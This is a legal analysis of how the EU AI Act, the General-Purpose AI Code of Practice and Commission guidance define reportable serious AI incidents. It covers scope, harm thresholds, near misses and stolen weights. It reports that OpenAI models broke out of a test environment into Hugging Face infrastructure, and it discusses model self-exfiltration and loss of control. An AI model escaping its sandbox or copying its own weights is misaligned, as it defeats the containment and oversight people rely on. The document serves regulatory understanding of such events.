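# Defining a serious AI incident for reporting: the EU rules for general-purpose AI and the OECD's incident definitions

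## What incident reporting is for and which rules apply to whom

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions have taken effect in stages since then. Two of its articles require companies to report serious incidents to public authorities. A serious incident is, roughly, an event in which AI leads to death or serious injury, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Article 55 covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and AI agents. Article 73 covers companies that supply AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring or surgery. EU law already requires similar reports from makers of medical devices, financial firms and operators of essential services.

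### Why regulators want reports

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives four reasons for incident reporting in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The first is early warning. If six hospitals each report that the same software led them to wrongly send a patient home, an authority can see a pattern that no hospital could see from its own case. Second, reporting makes providers, and to some extent users, answerable for how a product behaves after its sale. Third, it lets authorities correct a fault in time. Article 73 gives them seven days from a notification to take appropriate measures. Fourth, the Commission expects this oversight to build public trust in the technology.

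These aims do not all call for the same reporting threshold. Early warning works best with many reports, including reports of small failures. But the Commission also worries about reports that no one needs to act on, and it treats the word "serious" as a way to filter them out. Accountability gives companies a reason to read the definition narrowly, because reporting an incident may give the authority evidence for a fine.

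The draft guidance covers only high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. The same reasons for reporting also apply to models, and early warning perhaps matters more for them because thousands of products can be built on one model and inherit the same fault.

### Models, systems and the companies responsible for them

Suppose a company trains a large language model and offers it to the public as a chatbot. The company also sells access to the model to a medical software firm, which uses it to build a triage assistant that ranks patients by urgency based on the symptoms staff type in. A hospital buys the assistant for its emergency department.

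The chatbot and the triage assistant are both *AI systems*. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The language model built into both products is a *general-purpose AI model* (GPAI model), which means it can perform many different tasks and be used in a wide range of tools.

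If such a model is among the most advanced, it may be a *GPAI model with systemic risk*. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026), the Commission describes these risks as large-scale harms: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The working test is the amount of computing used to train the model. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, put the threshold for a GPAI model at 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25, a hundred times more. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken, were already above the systemic-risk threshold. The chatbot company's model is assumed here to be above it too.

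A *provider* develops an AI system or a GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. The chatbot company is the provider of both the model and the chatbot. The software firm is the provider of the triage assistant. The hospital is a *deployer* because it uses an AI system under its own authority in professional work. A nurse who asks the chatbot about her own headache at home is not a deployer.

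"High-risk" is easy to confuse with systemic risk, but it describes systems and depends on what the system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples including software that sorts job applications, credit scoring, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Annex III of the Act also names the triage of emergency patients. The same language model could run both a hospital's triage assistant, which is high-risk, and a recipe app, which is not.

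### Two reporting duties

Article 55(1)(c) applies to the chatbot company as provider of the model. The company must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible measures to correct them. It reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article does not set a deadline in days or define a serious incident specifically for models.

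Article 73 is far more detailed, and it binds the software firm as provider of a high-risk system. The firm reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the member state where the incident occurred. If the firm does not know where it occurred, then under the Commission's draft guidance it reports where the deployer has its business. The deadlines vary with the type of harm. The hospital must also immediately inform the software firm, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If the firm cannot be reached, the hospital takes over the firm's obligations. National authorities notify the Commission of every serious incident.

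If a patient dies after a wrong ranking, the software firm may therefore have to report on its system and the chatbot company on its model. Neither article allows one company's report to replace the other's.

But Article 73 has large exceptions. In the hospital example, if the triage assistant counts as a medical device, the AI Act requires the software firm to report only infringements of fundamental rights. A tool that systematically ranked patients of one ethnicity as less urgent could fall under Article 73, but a patient's death would fall under the medical-device rules. A similar limit applies to other listed high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent duties under EU law, which on the Commission's reading includes much of energy, water, transport and finance. Article 73 does not cover AI built into cars and aircraft.

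A 2026 amendment changed who receives some reports. Under the new Article 75(1a), companies that build a high-risk system on their own GPAI model, and providers of high-risk systems integrated into a very large online platform or search engine, report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. If the chatbot company launched its own tool for sorting job applications, it would report to the AI Office, which would forward the relevant information to the authority in the company's member state. National authorities remain responsible for systems built on a company's own model if those systems belong to regulated products, such as medical devices, or to certain sensitive areas, such as critical infrastructure.

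### When the duties began, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties of GPAI providers, including incident reporting, have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines, so it had no means of enforcing them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It gained those powers on 2 August 2026 and can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

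The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the recipients. A company that ignores such a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

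In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It is a little surprising that the Commission still had to ask for such basic facts fifteen months after the reporting duty began.

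The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed most duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament adopted this package of amendments on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. Legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

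Article 73 still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus doesn't change its starting date. The amended Article 113 delays only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The Commission's announcement doesn't make this distinction and refers only to postponing "the rules on high-risk AI systems". Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* also concludes that Article 73 was not delayed, and adds that the Omnibus brought incident reporting forward for AI in regulated products.

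Article 73 therefore applies formally but binds almost nobody in practice, because it addresses providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in Article 6, which belongs to the postponed Section 1. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new Chapter III dates, unless their design changes significantly from those dates on. The exemption is from "this Regulation" as a whole, so it includes Article 73. It also covers later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

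On this reading, a software firm whose triage assistant harms a patient in December 2026 has no duty under Article 73 that an authority could enforce. A court might take another view, but the text offers little support for one. Many authorities were also not ready to receive reports. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would serve as their single point of contact, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

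None of this affects GPAI models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted, while the Omnibus was still under negotiation, that a delay for high-risk systems would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over model providers, and this is true of the final text. So at the end of 2026, the reporting duty in Article 55 is the one with practical force. The draft guidance on Article 73 still matters because in it the Commission explains at length how it understands the definition of a serious incident.

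### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is too brief to show providers what a proper report looks like. The main guidance is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and its Commitment 9 covers serious incidents.

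The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories may rely on it to make their case, but under Recital 41 of the Omnibus, codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Such a presumption would mean that regulators took adherence to the Code as proof of compliance with the law. CSET wrote in 2025 that the Code offered one, which the recital contradicts. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

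In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Some signatories may not be committed to that chapter, since it is optional for companies that neither develop nor plan to develop a model with systemic risk, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list either.

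Refusing to sign the Code removes none of a company's legal duties. A non-signatory with a systemic-risk model on the EU market must still track, document and report serious incidents under Article 55, and it must show by other means that it does so adequately. In practice, it has to write its own procedure, including what it takes "without undue delay" to mean, and persuade the AI Office that the procedure is good enough. Regulators are still likely to judge the procedure against the Code. CSET expected the Code to indicate the depth and rigour that regulators would look for in companies that took another route.

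### The OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has its own definitions of AI incidents, a monitor that collects incidents from the news, and a common framework for reporting them. It cannot require companies to report. Its work matters for the EU rules because the Commission says, in the draft guidance and in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), that it seeks to align its approach with the OECD's.

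## Whether an event involving a model falls under the definition

Article 55 uses the term "serious incident" without explaining it, so anyone who has to judge an event starts from the Act's general definition in Article 3(49). It covers "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
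- (b) a "serious and irreversible disruption" to the running of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- (c) a breach of duties under EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

Harm (c) is a breach of law, while the other three are damage to people or things. If a recruitment tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, the event can fall under (c) even if nobody can show what each applicant lost.

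The list has no separate entry for financial loss, election interference or a company's loss of control over its own model, so such an event counts only if it also causes a listed harm. A leak of personal data, for example, may breach the EU's data protection law and so fall under (c).

Limiting serious incidents to the four harms in Article 3(49) fits poorly with the reason for regulating advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* requires signatories to assess loss of control as a systemic risk in every case. A model that copied itself to an outside server would be a clear example of loss of control, but if the copy hurt nobody, the event would match none of the four harms.

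The words "leads to" also mean that the harm must already have happened. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that legislators defined a serious incident as an outcome, although they built the rest of the Act around risk. Signatories of the Code need not be certain of the cause, however, and must also report when they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused the harm. The word "indirectly" covers harm that occurs through a human decision, as when a doctor relies on a wrong analysis of a scan.

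### "Incident or malfunctioning"

The Act does not define "incident" or require anyone to report incidents that are not serious. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission looked at how other EU laws define the term. Under the regulation on medical devices, incidents include malfunctions, user errors that stem from a device's design, and inadequate information from the manufacturer. Under NIS 2, the cybersecurity directive for essential services, they include events that compromise data or services. The Commission found that these definitions generally depend on actual or potential harm.

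The Commission defines an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance that the provider stated in its technical documentation. Examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. The wording of Article 3(49) implies that a malfunction is not an incident, but the Commission advises against drawing a strict line, and the distinction matters little because the definition covers both.

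The idea of a deviation is harder to apply to general-purpose models. Suppose a chatbot gives a user working instructions for making a poison, and the user uses it to kill someone. Because the model did what the user asked, its provider could argue that nothing deviated from plan and so there was no incident.

This argument is weak where the provider trained the model to refuse such requests, because answering them was unexpected behaviour. A provider that never trained its model to refuse would have a better case, so accepting the argument would reward less careful companies. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also counts against the argument. The official text on the European Commission's *Recital 115* page refers to cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident" and doesn't mention malfunction.

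The test based on technical documentation also fits general-purpose models poorly. The draft guidance ties it to the documents that Article 11 requires for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to fall short of. In practice, the phrase "incident or malfunctioning" will probably exclude few events in which a listed harm has occurred and the model contributed to it.

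### "Of an AI system"

The bigger difficulty is that Article 3(49) refers to systems, while Article 55 binds providers of models. Suppose the hospital's triage assistant wrongly ranks a patient as low priority and the patient dies. The incident is one "of an AI system", and that system belongs to the software firm. The chatbot company, which supplied the language model, could argue that its model had no incident under the Act.

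Article 55(1)(c) would still have meaning under the literal reading. People nearly always use a model through some system, so a model provider could still report incidents in systems that contain its model. But the reading would exclude events that involve no working system, such as the theft of a model from a server.

The European Commission dealt with the mismatch in July 2025. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that, in the Act's chapter on GPAI models, the AI Office counts an "incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose AI model" as serious if it results, even indirectly, in one of the harms in points (a) to (d). The Commission replaced "AI system" with "general-purpose AI model" and kept the list of harms. On this reading, the patient's death counts as an incident of the chatbot company's model if the model contributed to the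 wrong ranking.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines' interpretation. A court would probably accept the substitution, since Article 55 is addressed to model providers and Recital 115 describes a model as the cause of a serious incident.

### Cyberattacks and stolen weights

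In the same paragraph of the guidelines, the European Commission considers that the reporting duty also covers serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of the model's parameters. It reasons that such breaches may affect two other duties in Article 55: to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to protect the model against attack.

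The Code contains the same category. Measure 9.3 sets a separate reporting deadline for a "serious cybersecurity breach", alongside the deadlines for the four harms, and expressly includes "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" in that category. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. Samwald and colleagues define exfiltration as an unauthorised person, or the model itself, accessing the weights in secure storage or transferring them out of it. Because access alone is enough, an intruder who opened the storage but copied nothing could still trigger this category.

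Neither document explains when a breach is serious, or whether "cyberattacks" means attacks on the provider or attacks by its model on someone else. Measure 9.3 applies when the model's involvement "led to" the breach, which fits a model that breaks into another company's servers. The guidelines' phrase "related to the model" fits theft of the model at least as well. It makes sense to include both kinds of attack, because the Commission justifies the category partly by systemic risk, and the Code's systemic risks include large-scale cyberattacks that a model makes easier.

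It is less certain whether the cybersecurity breach category is binding. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails over any competing interpretation wherever the Code uses a term that Article 3 defines. Article 3 defines "serious incident" by four harms, and a cybersecurity breach is not one of them. Measure 9.3 can therefore be read as only setting the deadline for breaches that also cause a listed harm. On that reading, a cyberattack that seriously damaged property would have to be reported sooner than other property damage, but a theft of weights that had not yet hurt anyone would not have to be reported.

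Recital 115 also supports this objection. It covers serious incidents in one sentence and then, after "Furthermore", turns to cybersecurity, including leaks and model theft. Legislators evidently considered theft and placed it under the duty to protect the model. The Commission can't add a fifth harm to a statute through non-binding guidelines, especially when a breach can lead to a heavy fine.

The text also contains arguments for the Commission's side. In the Code's recitals, signatories accept that they should interpret the Safety and Security chapter by its purpose and in accordance with AI Office guidance, and the July 2025 guidelines are explicit on this point. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is about Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for risk, but its methods are also useful here. It interprets the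 Code by its wording, context and purpose, and by general principles such as *effet utile*, under which a provision should have practical effect.

These methods support reading cybersecurity breaches in Measure 9.3 as a separate category. The drafters listed them next to the four harms, which suggests that they meant a different kind of event. Stealing model weights rarely injures anyone when it happens, so listing it would achieve very little if the provider could wait for an injury before reporting. Early reports are also the most useful to the AI Office, because a provider can't recall a stolen copy. Supporters of this reading can add that nobody can apply Article 3(49) to models word for word anyway.

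This last point is weaker than it seems, because reading "model" for "system" only fits the definition to the companies that Article 55 names, while adding cybersecurity breaches changes what they must report. Based on the Act's wording alone, the objection is stronger, and a court could well agree with it.

A signatory would still be unwise to rely on that. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, so a signatory that concealed a theft of weights would break its commitment and weaken its main evidence of compliance. A non-signatory has made no such commitment. Only Article 55 can bind it, and it could challenge the Commission's interpretation in court. Meanwhile, the Commission suggests that it compare its measures with the Code's, and may send it more requests for information.

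### Testing and internal use before release

In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the AI Office's powers extend.

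A company that wants to keep a test outside the Act can cite several provisions. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a GPAI model. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before release. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory and does not fit a model's escape well. The Act also defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market, which a company still testing its model may not have done.

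The Code has a wider scope. In Commitment 9, signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the Code's recitals expressly include development before release. The European Commission says the lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, which gives a model its general abilities. Anything the provider develops from that run, before or after release, counts as the same model.

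Suppose the chatbot company has a model on the market and is testing a new version, trained further from the same pre-training run. If the new version causes a listed harm during the test, the incident involves a model already on the market, in the Commission's view. The company would therefore find it hard to rely on the exclusion for models before release. This holds even if the testers had switched off the safeguards, because the Code's general definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards.

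A new pre-training run creates a new model, so the company has a stronger argument that it need not yet report an event during that run. If it later releases the model, the lifecycle approach would bring the event into scope, but perhaps only months after it happened, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to report "without undue delay". Some duties do start before release. For example, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, even if training has not finished. Recital 115 also mentions development as a possible cause of a serious incident. These points favour reporting at once, but they don't override the plain wording of Article 2(8).

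Companies also use unreleased models internally. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. He calls it an open question whether and how far the Act applies to such use.

The guidelines answer part of that question by treating internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A company would therefore be the provider of an unreleased model if it used the model to screen job applicants in Paris or to run the safety filter of its public chatbot.

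A company that uses the model only to design experiments for its next model has a stronger case for exemption. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A commercial developer may find "solely" hard to satisfy, because its staff may use the same model to write contracts or product code. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

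### Events abroad, older models and modified models

Article 55 applies to any company that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If a developer sells nothing in the EU but another firm builds its model into a product and offers that product there, the Commission still treats the model as on the EU market and the developer as its provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding use in the EU, in which case the firm that brings the product to the EU becomes the model's provider.

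Neither Article 3(49) nor Article 55 requires the harm to occur in the EU. If the chatbot contributes to a death in Canada and the same model is available in Europe, the text supports a report. So does the aim of early warning, because the same fault could kill someone in Lyon. Article 55(1)(c) does not limit reporting to incidents that affect the EU market, though a provider might argue that it should, because the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on that market. Location matters more for harm (c), because events entirely outside the EU will seldom breach EU law.

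For models that reached the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this extension to a model's entire lifecycle and takes a broad view of what counts as the same model. A provider could therefore claim the later date for a version it released in 2026, if that version came from the same pre-training run as a model it released before August 2025.

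A provider that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download still has the duty, because the Act's open-source exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk. Another company that modifies such a model can become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Below that level, the original developer normally remains the only provider.

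### Near misses

Samwald and colleagues define a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but ultimately did not. If the triage assistant wrongly sends a patient home and a nurse notices in time, that is a near miss. Signatories have to use such events in four places:

- Under Measure 1.3, near misses that suggest unacceptable systemic risk are a reason to reassess the company's Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages these risks.
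- Under Measure 2.1, the company takes information about near misses into account when it identifies the systemic risks of a model.
- Under Measure 7.6, the company must update its Model Report, its risk documentation for a particular model, if near misses materially undermine the case that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office gets access to the new version within five business days of its confirmation.
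- Under Measure 9.2, a report on a serious incident includes any connected patterns from monitoring after release, such as data on near misses. The initial report can leave this out.

None of these measures requires a separate report on a near miss. Commitment 9 covers only serious incidents, and under Article 3(49) a serious incident requires actual harm. The AI Office may still learn of a near miss from an updated Model Report or a voluntary report by the provider. The Commission's guidelines state that the AI Office "expects proactive reporting" from providers of models with systemic risk, in addition to their duty to report serious incidents.

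In any case, companies need to record near misses as they happen. According to the Code's recitals, the information that explains a serious incident is often scattered and may be overwritten before the company learns of the harm.

Measures 1.3 and 7.6 also refer to near misses that involve similar models, which can include a competitor's. If one company's model nearly causes a disaster, other companies with comparable models should reconsider their own risks, but they may never hear about it without a duty to report near misses.

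The dispute over cybersecurity also affects the line between a near miss and a serious incident. A failed attempt to steal weights is at most a near miss on either view. If the thief succeeds but has not yet used the model, the Commission would call it a serious incident, while a company that relies on the four harms would call it a near miss that it need not report.

### Deciding whether an event is in scope

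1. Does the event involve a GPAI model with systemic risk? If not, Article 55 does not apply, though Article 73 may.
2. Is the model on the EU market? This includes other versions from the same pre-training run, products that contain the model, and the internal uses that the Commission treats as release. If the answer is no, coverage is uncertain for a model that the company is testing for release, and unlikely for one that serves only research.
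3. Did the company first release the model before 2 August 2025? If so, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply.
4. Has one of the four harms occurred, and did the model lead to it, directly or indirectly? If so, or if the company reasonably suspects such a link, the event is in scope.
5. If there was no listed harm, was there a serious cybersecurity breach? The Commission expects a report, and a signatory should send one even though the legal basis is open to challenge.
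6. If there was no such breach either, could a serious incident have happened? The event is then a near miss, which a signatory uses in its risk assessments but need not report separately.

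## Whether the harm is serious enough

A death always counts as a serious incident. For most other harms, the Act requires the injury, disruption or damage to be "serious" but does not say how to measure that. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* asked early on how companies could assess the threshold uniformly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry, which found the definition's vague terms confusing when trying to build reporting procedures.

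### The Commission's draft guidance

The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 gives the fullest official explanation of the four harms. The Commission published it with a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and accepted comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins wrote at the time that a final version would follow and probably apply from 2 August 2026.

There appears to be no final version yet. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page written by Latvia's central bank after the Digital Omnibus, still lists the document as a draft. The Commission has less reason to hurry now that the high-risk rules have been postponed.

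The draft is visibly unfinished. In five places the European Commission left the placeholder "[…]" where a criterion or an example should be:

- paragraph 30, on what counts as serious harm to the environment;
- paragraph 41, which should give an example of how the rule for medical devices works;
- paragraph 43, on changes to a system that could hinder an investigation;
- paragraph 45, on what cooperation with the authorities includes;
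- paragraph 48, on when a deployer may treat the provider as unreachable.

Paragraph 46 should explain when a provider needs to contact a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale, but it breaks off after a colon. Only the gap in paragraph 30 concerns seriousness. The draft also leaves many questions unanswered in passages that look complete.

The bigger problem for providers of GPAI models is that the draft excludes them. Paragraph 50 refers them to Commitment 9 of the Code and to the July 2025 guidelines, and says they will get a separate template. Neither the Code nor the guidelines explain when an injury or a broken machine is serious, so model providers can only apply the draft by analogy.

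The analogy has a sound basis, because the guidelines refer to the same four harms in Article 3(49). If a night in hospital is serious when a triage assistant causes it, it should also be serious when the language model inside the assistant does. But a model provider could not rely on the draft as a defence. The AI Office might set a lower threshold for models on the ground that one faulty model can affect thousands of products. The Commission has not committed itself even for high-risk systems. Its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, the consultation questionnaire, carries a disclaimer that it does not prejudge the final decision.

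The European Commission writes in a footnote to the draft's part on health that an assessment of seriousness should generally consider the harm's scale, scope and monetary value. The remark applies to all the harms, but the Commission doesn't explain how much weight these factors have against the specific tests.

### Harm to health

The draft's tests for health are its most concrete. According to the European Commission, serious harm to health can include:

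- an illness or injury that threatens the person's life;
- impairment of part of the body or of how it works, whether temporary or permanent;
- a condition that requires a hospital stay or prolongs one;
- medical or surgical intervention to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment;
- a chronic disease or a serious psychological disease;
- foetal distress, the death of a foetus, or a birth defect.

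The Commission adapted this list from EU guidance on medical devices. The threshold is fairly low. Serious harm to one person is enough, and one unplanned night in hospital counts as serious. Suppose a user asks the chatbot how many painkillers she can safely take, receives a figure three times too high and follows it. An emergency department gives her an antidote and sends her home the same evening. She was never admitted and has no lasting injury, but the harm is serious because the treatment prevented organ damage. If she had only phoned a doctor, who told her that the dose was harmless, the harm would not be serious. The draft gives "professional medical care" as an example of an intervention, but not every visit to a doctor counts, because the care has to prevent something grave.

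"Temporary impairment" is less clear because the Commission sets no minimum duration. Read literally, the term covers a hand that goes numb for an hour. The word "serious" in the Act should exclude such a case, but a provider cannot tell whether a week is long enough.

Psychological harm probably matters most for chatbots. The Commission considers a disease serious when it impairs significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. This test would probably cover a user who becomes convinced, over weeks of conversation with a chatbot, that his neighbours are spying on him, and who stops going to work. It would not cover a user who feels upset or lonely after a conversation, because distress is not a disease.

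The Commission does not say whether a doctor must have diagnosed the disease or how long it must last. It also does not address a chatbot that worsens an existing mental illness, although it expressly counts a longer hospital stay as well as a new one. A model provider may also find it hard to judge how serious the harm is, because it may see the conversations but seldom sees whether the user still goes to work. If the user attempts suicide and needs hospital treatment, the hospital stay is enough.

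The list is also poorly suited to small harms that affect many people. If a chatbot gave a million users the same bad advice about food storage and each was ill for a day, none of them would have suffered anything on the list. Article 3(49) refers to "a person's health", which suggests judging each person's harm separately, but the footnote on scale and scope suggests considering the harms together. A provider that learned of such a case would do better to report it, though the text does not clearly require this.

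### Disruption of critical infrastructure

Under point (b), a disruption must be both serious and irreversible. Critical infrastructure means any asset, facility, network or system necessary for an essential service, a definition the Act takes from the EU's directive on critical entities.

The first condition is easy to meet. The European Commission's three examples of a serious disruption are ones that might cause an imminent threat to life or physical safety, the destruction of key infrastructure, or "disruption in social and economic activities". The third example covers almost any failure of a power grid or a payment network.

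If an operator has reported an incident under the NIS 2 directive because it caused severe operational disruption, the Commission also treats the disruption as serious under the AI Act. The disruption must still be irreversible, and an AI system must still have caused it.

Most events will therefore pass or fail on irreversibility. The Commission lists five signs of it:

- Someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or the event destroyed specialised equipment that is not readily available.
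- Water, soil or air is contaminated.
- Essential records, such as patient data, civil registries or financial transactions, are lost or corrupted and nobody can reliably restore them.
- A critical node, such as a rail junction or a power substation, is permanently out of action, and repairing or replacing it would take years.
- A satellite is lost, and replacing it requires a procedure that typically lasts years.

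Suppose a grid operator uses an AI agent built on the chatbot company's model. The agent wrongly disconnects several substations, and a region loses power for 36 hours until engineers reconnect them. The engineers find no damage. The power cut was serious but reversible, so it falls outside (b).

The power cut could still be a serious incident for another reason. If a patient at home died because her ventilator stopped, the death would count under (a). If the power cut destroyed a hospital's records and there was no backup, the loss would match the third sign of irreversibility even though the power came back. A provider therefore has to look at the consequences of a disruption even after service is restored.

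Providers must report disruptions of this kind to the authority within two days, and the Commission wants an initial report if it is still unclear by then whether the disruption is irreversible. After a 36-hour power cut, the provider may already know that everything works. If the power were still off after 60 hours and engineers had not yet inspected the transformers, the provider would have had to report before knowing whether the disruption was irreversible.

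The five signs are broader than the ordinary meaning of "irreversible", since people can rebuild a destroyed substation and can often clean up contaminated soil. In effect, the Commission uses the word for damage that takes a very long time to repair, but it is not consistent about how long. For a critical node, the sign refers to lead times of years, but for specialised equipment it is enough that a replacement is "not readily available". A transformer that takes eight months to deliver would meet the sign for equipment but not the one for nodes. The sign for contamination specifies no duration or quantity.

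This test matters more for model providers than for the companies that the draft addresses. Providers of high-risk systems for energy, water and similar infrastructure would rarely report under point (b), because of the exception for sectors with equivalent reporting duties. Article 55 has no such exception. If an AI model helped someone shut down a country's payment system for three days, the model's provider might have to report under (b) only if the disruption counted as irreversible. The Commission might still expect a report of a serious cybersecurity breach, but the legal basis for that category is weaker.

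A short blackout can reveal as much about a dangerous model as a long one, so requiring irreversibility is a poor way to select incidents for early warning. The Commission can't remove this requirement through guidance, though, because it is in the Act itself.

### Breaches of fundamental rights

Point (c), on breaches of fundamental rights, lacks the word "serious", which qualifies the other harms. Under a literal reading, a single unlawful disclosure of one user's medical history would be a serious incident, because data protection law protects a fundamental right.

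The European Commission rejects this reading. It argues that point (c) should be read narrowly because the reporting duty applies only to serious incidents. It says providers should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", referring to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. This adds two conditions to the text, on how badly the breach affects a right and how many people it affects.

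The legal argument for these conditions is rather circular. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to a listed harm, so the Commission cannot easily use the name "serious incident" to exclude cases that the list covers. Legislators wrote "serious" in the other three points and may have left it out of the point on fundamental rights because they considered any breach of those rights serious. The OECD included the word in the corresponding part of its definition, so legislators had an obvious alternative.

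The Commission's practical argument is better. Companies breach data protection law in minor ways all the time, and an authority that had to read a report about each breach would have little time for anything else. Legislators are also unlikely to have wanted a report about every late reply to a request for personal data while excluding a 36-hour blackout. A court might accept some filter for these reasons, but it could exclude only minor breaches from reporting and reject the condition of large scale.

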